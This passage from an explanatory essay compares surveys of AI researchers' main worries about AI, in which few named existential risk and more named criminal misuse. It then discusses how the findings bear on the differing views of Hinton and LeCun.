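A much larger survey gives a different impression of ordinary researchers. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 of them to name the one thing that most worried them about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment or control. The most common answer, at about 11%, was deliberate misuse by criminals and others. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as support for Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal" technology. The survey shows that many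 of the two men's peers have similar priorities, but not whether those peers have seen how they deal with objections.

The result conflicts with Field's less than it appears to. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but most of those people could still name something else as their greatest worry. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about fraud. Both surveys are also old for this subject, and researchers may answer differently given how AI has developed since.

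O'Donovan and colleagues mention a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a new technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed, because they know how much can go wrong. This pattern is a poor guide to either Hinton or LeCun. It fits Hinton, who says nobody can estimate the danger, but it would suggest that LeCun has only read about neural networks, when he has worked on them for about forty years.
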